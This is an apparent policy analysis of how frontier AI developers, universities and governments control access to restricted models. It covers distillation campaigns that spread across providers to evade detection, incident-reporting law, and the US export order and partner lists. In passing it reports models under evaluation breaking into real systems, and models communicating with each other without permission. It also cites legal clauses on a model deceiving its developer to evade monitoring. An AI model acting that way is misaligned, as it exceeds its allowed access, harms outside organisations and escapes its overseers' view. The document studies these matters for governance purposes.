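A banned user can try another company's model. A joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) described operators who spread their activity across several providers so that no single one would detect it. When one route was blocked, their software switched to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had already described three such campaigns, with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, and called for coordinated action by companies and policymakers.

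The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum. Its members in May 2026 were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and dangerous capabilities. Threat information can include possible attackers and technical traces of their activity. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring or building profiles of attackers.

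The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* confirms that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws. It does not say whether they share the names of banned users. The closest public evidence comes from *Frontier Model Forum*, an article for companies that buy AI services. It cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing detection methods and information about violations of their terms to counter distillation.

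Developers also publish some of what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* appeared on 30 September and described activity that began in the first week of July. Such reports reach companies outside the Forum, but they can arrive too late to stop someone who has moved to another model.

Privacy law makes it risky for a developer to send a competitor a customer's name and prompts. The developer would need a lawful reason to share personal data and should share no more than that purpose requires. It may also have promised the customer confidentiality. The network address from which a stolen key was used, or a distinctive attack pattern, reveals less about a person than a transcript does and may be more useful for finding the same attacker elsewhere.

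Antitrust law is a concern because the members are rivals, and the Forum has built legal and technical procedures to comply with it. Sharing technical signs of an attack is easier to defend than agreeing to refuse someone service, which could look like a boycott. It is safer for each developer to investigate the information and make its own decision. This also protects users, because if every developer copied one company's wrongful ban, a safety researcher could lose access to all the leading closed models at once.

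Companies may also hold back warnings if sharing one creates a duty to report the incident to a regulator. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. That would encourage early warnings about uncertain cases, but a company could also use the separation to keep a serious case from regulators.

The agreement would have been little help to the university on Friday night. Google and Anthropic belong to the Forum, but the university does not. The Forum also distinguishes sharing knowledge from responding to a live incident, and it plans to include other AI developers first. Universities and outside evaluators will need direct contacts at the companies whose models they use.

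### Sharing among program members

Members of a trusted-access program can also warn one another, unless their contracts prevent it. Anthropic loosened Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms in May, and partners can now tell organizations outside the program about cyber threats they find. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had asked for the change, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which quotes Anthropic as saying it adapted the terms as the program matured.

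The change was especially useful to hospitals, which had little representation in the program at the time but use much of the same software as its members. A partner that found a flaw could now warn them, but would still have to time the warning carefully, since details sent before a repair is available could also help attackers.

Anthropic's explanation concerned cyber threats that partners discovered, and the reported change did not require members to tell each other about a stolen login or a suspicious employee. Such a warning could matter when several members use the same contractor, as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview through a vendor showed. Anthropic could require members to report these incidents to it and could then alert the others without naming the organization involved.

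## What must be reported to governments, and what can they order?

Developers don't have to report most misuse of a restricted model to governments, because the laws that require incident reports mainly cover deaths, very large losses and serious breaches. In the hypothetical case of the stolen university key, no AI law would have required anyone to tell a regulator unless the thief had done serious harm, and California might not have required a report even then.

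### Which incidents count

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means, but those that sign the Code accept fixed deadlines. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

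California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have further duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also uses the same definition of a reportable incident.

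| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | 3% of yearly global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
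| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | The same, plus a separate entry for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
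| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027 |

Pozza, Scott and White call New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law. California requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but its law sets no fine if they don't.

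Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

California and New York recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured;
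- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

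### Three cases

In each of these cases, any duty to report would fall on the developer.

| Case | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user attempts misuse and the model blocks it | No report | No report |
| An outsider uses a restricted model without causing harm | Probably no report | No report |
| A model under test breaks into real systems | Probably a report within five days, if the breach is serious and the Act covers testing | No report, unless it causes death, injury or enormous damage, or the deception clause applies |

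If a vetted penetration tester asks for ransomware, a classifier blocks the answer and nobody is harmed, neither definition applies. Under the Code, this would be at most a "near miss", which companies have to report only as part of a pattern that they can reasonably connect to an actual serious incident. Without such a connection, the developer could keep a record of a hundred blocked attempts by the same person and never send it to a regulator.

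California's 24-hour rule has the same limit. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a user is clearly planning to poison someone and the model refuses to help, no critical safety incident has occurred yet, so this law does not require the developer to call the police, though a responsible developer would.

Even successful misuse may not count as a catastrophic risk under California's law, which includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If an approved tester personally directed an attack that shut down several hospitals, the attack would seem to fall outside this definition even if the damage exceeded $1 billion. Under the Code, the developer might have to report the same attack within two or five days, because the Code also covers harm that the model's involvement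 led to indirectly.

The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April is an example of the second case. The outsiders reportedly could use the model but did not have its weights, and there is no report that anyone was hurt, so the incident does not meet California's definition. Whether the Code applies is a little less clear. Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches that the model's involvement led to, but in this incident the breach is what gave the outsiders access to the model. If they had seen other customers' personal data, privacy law might have required a separate report.

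The Code fits the third case best because it lists cyberattacks and applies throughout a model's lifecycle. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code in 2025. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended by 29 July, the day before the company told the public.

The deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so an evaluator that is slow to tell the developer can delay it. For example, AISI told OpenAI about the July incident six days after discovering it. If the incident was serious enough to report, OpenAI's five-day deadline would have fallen 11 days after AISI's discovery.

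A developer could still argue that a break-in was not reportable, because a cybersecurity breach is not among the Act's four kinds of harm and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. For example, if a model entered a company's network, copied a few files and damaged nothing, the Code's five-day deadline would seem to apply, but the incident might not be "serious" under the Act.

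In California, the deception clause is the closest match for the third case. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, which is reckless but not clearly deceptive toward Anthropic. OpenAI's models had communicated with each other without permission, which is closer to deception. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because a hacking exercise is not obviously such a test. The state would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

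### The other parties

A cloud platform that only hosts another company's model has no duty to report under California's law, because it did not train the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have this duty for models they train themselves. Other laws may require a platform to report an attack on its own service. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud providers to report significant incidents, but a customer's misuse of a model that works normally would rarely count as one.

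Evaluators have no duty under the California law either. The law counts the computing power used to fine-tune a model, but a researcher who fine-tunes someone else's model uses far less than the threshold. Giving an evaluator access does not count as deploying the model, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report first. New York goes further and exempts accredited universities, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

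Any of these parties can report voluntarily. California accepts reports from the public, and so will New York, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Code requires developers to tell users and other third parties about reporting channels. But an evaluator that reports its client to a regulator risks losing the client. California protects a frontier developer's safety employees from retaliation but probably does not protect an outside evaluator's staff.

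The developer may therefore have to report an incident without having the evidence. The Code calls for a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs to the model. For Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock, AWS has those inputs and Anthropic does not. Anthropic could submit an incomplete report and say what was missing. AWS could supply the inputs, but neither the Code nor the California law requires it to.

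Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness. Regulations and standards usually make developers and deployers responsible for monitoring, but signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and downstream products. In one study they cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, either before automated monitors did or where there were none. The study covers production incidents in general, so the share for misuse could be quite different.

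Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, which mature high-risk industries routinely collect to detect danger. They propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. These reports would be especially useful for trusted-access programs, where a blocked request or a stolen login can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

### Does the EU Act cover a model still in testing?

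The AI Act has two research exemptions. One covers models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The scientific exemption probably does not help much. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research reads the word "sole" in the exemption strictly, so a model that a company also plans to sell would not qualify. Pistillo compares the Act with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. Deliberately giving a model a flaw in order to study it would count as scientific research, but a hacking test on a future commercial model would probably count as product research.

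The dispute is therefore mostly about the pre-release exemption. A company can argue that lawmakers meant to exempt testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, and that an accident does not change the purpose of the test. The exemption excludes real-world testing, but this does not clearly defeat the argument, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial intended to gather data, and nobody planned the break-ins as a trial.

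One reply is that the company may already have put the model into service by using it internally. Under the Act's recitals, a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. Pistillo concludes that this covers most internal use, though arguably not testing before that point. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

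The Act's safety duties may also apply before release. The European Commission says companies must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market, and it would be odd if they had no duty to run those tests safely. The exemption is weakest when a company retests a model already on sale without its safeguards, because both versions can count as the same model under the Code.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the law needs updating if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the existing text cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His reading may be good policy, but a court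 would still have to find support for it in the Act's wording.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI. A spokesperson said it had only sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

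The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. The unit responsible for using those powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

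*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The answers on monitoring could give regulators their first detailed picture of how companies monitor for misuse, though they may stay confidential.

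The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected organizations in the EU. MLex reported in early September that a German website had been targeted in another incident involving OpenAI's models, which would make it easier to establish a link to the EU.

If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine the company. The Act also lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that fines are the limit of the AI Office's power and that it cannot restrict a model from the market. He is right that the Office itself cannot switch off a model, but a large fine for ignoring a recall request would put considerable pressure on the company.

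### The US order of June 2026

The most drastic intervention so far used export-control law, which the US government had not previously applied to AI models in this way. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even inside the United States.

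Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every leading developer would stop all new releases, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

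Vetting did not give Anthropic an easy way to exempt its approved users, because a trusted-access program can establish that a company is a legitimate American security firm without recording the nationality of everyone who uses its account. WireByte's *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) reported that some early testers, including the security firms Dragos and Cisco, still had preview access a week later. This is weak evidence that program members got special treatment under the order, since WireByte is a minor outlet and "preview" may refer to the older Mythos Preview.

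Mayer Brown reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had since authorized release to specific trusted partners. By 1 July, 19 days after the order, Anthropic was restoring access to both models.

The legal basis for the order is still in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a provider exports anything when a foreign user sends a prompt and gets a reply. If access alone counts as an export, the government can control who uses a model even when nobody gets a copy. Otherwise, it would need another law to do what it did in June.

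The order was also a poor tool for dealing with misuse. It divided users by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether someone intends to attack a hospital, and it cut off honest defenders along with everyone else. California's law, by contrast, lets the state seek fines but does not let officials suspend a model or an individual user.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

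Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, so an auditor that examines only the developer may miss monitoring on their cloud platforms.

A company could make some of its promises binding by adding them to the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which also gives companies a reason to keep their published promises vague.

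### Who pays for the damage?

A victim would normally have to sue under ordinary liability law. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's AI law, and IRMI notes that New York's law gives private parties no right to sue. California's law leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a developer that meets every reporting deadline can still be liable for negligence.

In the stolen-key example, the thief would be liable for damage to the hospital but might be impossible to find. The hospital could claim that the university was careless with its key, that Google responded too slowly to a flag, or that Anthropic relaxed its safeguards without enough monitoring. For each claim, the hospital would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused the damage. All three defendants could reply that they could not have foreseen the crime,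 or that the thief would have succeeded without Claude.

Companies can agree by contract which of them pays, but that does not stop an outside victim from suing any of them. OpenAI's August terms required approved customers to cover its costs in such a lawsuit, but a small testing firm may not have enough money, so OpenAI could bear the loss.

The victim of an evaluation accident would have a more direct claim, because no criminal act comes between the test and the damage. The evaluator may have been careless in isolating the test environment, and the developer may have been careless in checking it. A court could divide the blame between them even if their contract called the duty "joint". A university would usually also be responsible for mistakes its employees make at work.

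The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It does not compensate companies for their own losses, so it would have been little help to the organizations that the models broke into.

Courts have given little guidance on how to divide liability for structured access. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected with the Hugging Face incident, but the incident arose from an internal OpenAI test. Even a ruling against OpenAI would not establish what a cloud platform owes a victim when it sees a suspicious prompt, or how much checking a developer must do before trusting an approved user.

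## Should developers, independent bodies or governments hold the main responsibility?

Developers currently make most of the decisions about whom to trust with a restricted model. Courts can divide the blame only after an attack. Some researchers would prefer that universities or an independent body admit users and take responsibility for their conduct. Since June 2026, the White House has also helped choose who gets early access to the newest American models.

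Even if an independent body or a government decides who gets access, the developer or a cloud platform still runs the model, receives the prompts and can cut users off. Anyone who wants to give that body or government the main responsibility therefore has to explain how it would find out about misuse.

### The developer decides

The developer usually has the logs, always controls the model's own safeguards, and can act within seconds. No university or ministry had the records needed to link the thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaign against Anthropic.

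The Frontier Model Forum proposes that the affected developer lead the response to an incident. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wants companies to keep control of releases. It favors having them voluntarily show new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before launch so that the government can identify threats. This needs no new law, and Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models for such tests since 2024. The institute's main worry about going further is that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power.

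The strongest objection to giving developers the main responsibility is that they have a stake in who gets access. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) studied six developers and interviewed outside researchers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They called developers "gatekeepers" who can favor research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs. Applicants without such contacts sometimes got no reply.

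This evidence is from 2024 and partly informal. Longpre and colleagues attribute some of the silence to a backlog of applications. Written rules have since made favoritism harder, but only in the cybersecurity programs.

### A university or independent body decides

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers let universities, government bodies or civil society organizations choose which researchers get access. The developer would give each partner organization its own API keys and could trace all traffic from those keys back to the organization. In exchange for this autonomy, partners "would be responsible for any misuse tied to their API keys". The developer would keep some control over access.

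The University of Michigan has similarly served as the trusted intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the National AI Research Resource, which already distributes computing credits donated by developers, fill this role in a trial with AI models. It could help choose the first partners, including foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which studies and builds open models.

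Under this arrangement, the company whose product is under study no longer chooses the researchers. The partners also share the work of vetting, since each reviews its own people. A university knows whether an applicant works in its virology department, and it can discipline a researcher who lies, which is often a stronger deterrent than losing an account.

Much depends on who picks the partners because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, a company could choose only a few or leave out its critics. Harrington and Vermeulen address seven of their eight recommendations to industry and the last, an "independently mediated structured researcher access program", to policymakers. Their proposals range from practical changes to long-term goals that will probably need policy intervention. A program created by law would at least spare researchers from depending on the goodwill of the companies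 they criticize.

### Could an intermediary see enough?

With only an API key, a university can see how much its researchers use the model but little of what they ask. To monitor them, the university would have to send every request through its own server and record it. It could then compare each prompt with the researcher's approved plan. This is valuable for dual-use work because the developer often sees only the prompt.

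The university would still miss a lot of misuse, because it could not recognize a user who split a project among accounts at several institutions and would not have the developer's classifier scores. Few universities employ people who can tell a jailbreak study from an attempt to extract instructions for a weapon, and fewer have them available outside working hours. Some academics would also object to their employer reading their unpublished ideas.

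A workable version would probably split the job between the university and the developer. The university could attach a code to each researcher's requests without giving the developer a name. The developer would run its usual monitors and send any flag to the university, which would look up the person and the project. The code would also let the developer suspend one researcher without cutting off the whole university. The university would take over admitting researchers and much of the investigation, but the developer would still have to detect misuse. How well this worked would depend on the university's willingness to respond to flags.

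A harder problem is that Longpre and colleagues do not define "responsible." It could mean that the university disciplines the researcher, loses its keys, or pays for the damage. A small college could agree to discipline a researcher but not to pay for the damage. If a partner loses its keys whenever one person misuses them, hundreds of honest colleagues lose access too. Independent researchers would need an organization to sponsor them, and it would be taking this risk for people it barely knows.

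### The government decides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directed officials to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners.

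All of this is formally voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot use the order to demand an explanation.

The "voluntary" label soon became less credible. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic ten days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) attributes this restriction to the pressure on Anthropic. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light.

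In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials were choosing which companies could use the latest models. An anonymous source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts, such as those through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products overnight might treat any request as an order. By October, Anthropic's published rules mentioned government involvement only for its highest tier. Either the government had less control than CNBC's source expected, or it was exercising that control out of public view.

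### Nobody knows how to qualify

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reported roughly 100 approved organizations in early August and no published criteria for approval. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place on the list as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Developers also lacked clear standards for releases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the administration itself did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it.

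The administration finished a framework in early August and discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House, but did not publish it or the list of trusted partners. A person familiar with the briefing said that even "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" had no clear definition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for the framework to be published. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including who had been allowed to read it.

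Some confusion is normal in a program a few months old, but a hospital software company that wants early access so it can repair its products cannot prepare an application without knowing what officials are looking for. Companies that already talk to the White House have a large advantage.

### What governments can and cannot contribute

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes the best case for a strong government role. It points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, secure computing facilities and the ability to coordinate with other countries. No company can reproduce these. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a seemingly respectable testing firm is a front for a foreign military, which a passport check or business register would not reveal. OpenAI would also benefit from government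 involvement, because a government that approved a partner would share the blame if the partner turned out to be dishonest.

Several critics accept part of this case. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. They object to officials using such power in secret, without clear criteria or a way to appeal. The center describes a hypothetical administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but if the list were secret, the public might not find out.

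The courts may offer less protection than they seem to. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that judges would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme because the order cites no law that authorizes one. But a company that gives in to an informal request has no permit decision to challenge, and a company that the developer rejected at an official's suggestion would find it even harder to bring a case.

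National security control also tends to divide users by country. RUSI warns that the June cutoff showed allies how easily they could lose access to an American model overnight, and gave them another reason to build their own or adopt Chinese models with downloadable weights. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could keep new models from AISI.

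The exclusion may also improve security less than officials hope. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Nolan reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. A criminal who cannot become a trusted partner can use an open-weight model instead, while a foreign hospital that wanted the American model for defense has to wait.

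Published rules would address some of these objections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function they perform. It also proposes that independent federally funded research centers assess the testing standards, because the NSA director currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move oversight to a civilian agency. RUSI contrasts the White House's approach with that of the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are written into a public law.

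None of these changes would help the government detect misuse. The order covers the selection of partners but assigns nobody to monitor what they do with the model. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so the government acts when partners are selected and again after a crime. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration, which could give officials some view of their work. The developer is still responsible for monitoring partners between their selection and any crime.

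### Platform data and genetic data

Two older systems let outsiders work with sensitive material under public rules. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to vetted researchers who study risks to society. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database of genetic and health information from participants in medical studies.

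| | Platform data under Article 40 | Genetic data in dbGaP |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets | A national regulator, usually the one where the platform has its European headquarters | An NIH committee, after the researcher's institution has signed the application |
| Who monitors | Mostly the researcher's institution; the regulator can investigate on its own initiative or after a tip | The institution, which must report breaches within 24 hours; NIH reviews yearly reports |
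| Who sanctions | The regulator ends a researcher's access; the European Commission can fine a platform | NIH suspends or bars the researcher; the institution can discipline them |

Under Article 40, researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it cannot reject a researcher because it dislikes the project.

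The dangers of looser access were already known in Europe. In 2014 an academic at Cambridge University used a personality-quiz app to collect data on what Facebook later estimated to be as many as 87 million people, and passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in 2015 and accepted assurances that the data had been deleted. The case shows how little a company may know about data once it has left its servers. It does not show how Article 40 would have performed, because the academic collected the data through Facebook's ordinary access for app developers.

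The vetted-researcher scheme has accepted applications only since October 2025, so it is too early to judge how often its researchers break the rules. Platforms have a longer record, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to publicly available data under another part of Article 40. AI developers that turn away a qualified researcher face no comparable penalty.

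In dbGaP's best-known case, a professor at Cleveland State University used genetic data for research on race and intelligence. Other scientists read the published work and complained. NIH concluded that the professor had violated the terms of access and imposed a three-year ban, and the university dismissed the professor in 2022. The professor sued, calling the dismissal retaliation for controversial research. The university had signed the application and NIH had approved it, but neither noticed the problem before outsiders did. Each then imposed a sanction that the other could not.

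Published access criteria can still exclude researchers by country. In April 2025, NIH stopped giving institutions in China, Russia and four other countries access to its controlled databases. Because the rule was public, the excluded researchers at least knew why, and other scientists could debate whether it made sense.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A committee can list a dataset's contents and decide that a project needs genetic markers but not home addresses, but it cannot list everything a model might produce. The same model that helps with an approved study of toxins can then help with an unapproved one.

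The people at risk are different too. NIH's committees mostly protect the volunteers whose data researchers will use, and check each project against what those volunteers agreed to. A person who misuses a model can harm people in a hospital or city with no connection to the research. Nobody on a review committee represents those people, and they never gave consent that a committee could check.

Publications would rarely reveal misuse of AI models. The Cleveland State case came to light because the professor wanted people to read the results. Someone who uses a model to break into a bank has no reason to publish, so detection has to come from logs or victims.

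In other ways AI models are easier to control. Researchers have traditionally downloaded copies of dbGaP data, and NIH cannot be certain that every copy has been deleted when a project ends. A developer can cut off access to a hosted model at once and still have a record of its use. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, in effect adopted structured access for similar reasons when it moved researchers from downloaded copies to its own cloud platform.

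Requests to study AI models also need faster decisions than Article 40 requests. A regulator can take months over one of those because platform data will usually still be worth studying afterward. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 within about five months, so a researcher who waits that long for permission may end up studying a model that customers no longer use.

Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that Article 40 could already cover AI models built into very large platforms, and mention that two civil society groups requested data about the public's use of Microsoft's Copilot. Even if the groups succeed, researchers would get data about how people use a product, not permission to test a model with fewer safeguards.

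### Where the positions really differ

The three camps disagree less than they appear to about who can see misuse. Longpre and colleagues would leave usage traffic with the developer, as the White House does. They still disagree about whether anyone else should be able to check what the developer reports. A university with its own gateway could use its logs to check a developer's accusation against one of its researchers, but a government that only approves a list of names could not.

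Developers, independent bodies and governments differ more over wrong refusals. Whoever decides will be blamed if an approved user causes a disaster, but nobody is likely to blame them if a flaw goes unnoticed because they rejected the researcher who would have found it. Suppose an honest researcher's work brings the public 1 unit of benefit and one case of misuse does 50 units of harm. The public then gains from admitting anyone whose chance of misuse is below about 2%. Now suppose a university makes the decision, and would bear half the harm, through lawsuits and lost access, but receive only a tenth of the benefit. The university gains only from admitting people whose chance of misuse is below about 0.4%, so it would turn away everyone between 0.4% and 2%, even though the public would benefit from their admission.

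These numbers are invented, but the same pressure affects developers and officials. Developers may also have reason to refuse their critics, and officials to refuse their political opponents. Penalizing universities for every misuse, as one reading of the Longpre proposal would, could therefore replace biased refusals with overcautious ones. The fine against X suggests that penalizing unjustified refusals as well could counter this.

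Accountability depends on whether anyone can identify the decision and the person who made it. De Mooy asks that the government give developers written reasons, set a time limit after which a model is released by default, allow an appeal to a different authority and publish yearly figures. The same demands would suit a developer or a university that vets users, except for approval by default, which would be reckless for someone seeking exploit tools. At present, a researcher whom an Article 40 regulator rejects can challenge a named public body under written criteria, while one whom Anthropic rejects can reapply to Anthropic. A company missing from the White House's list may not know whether anyone considered it.
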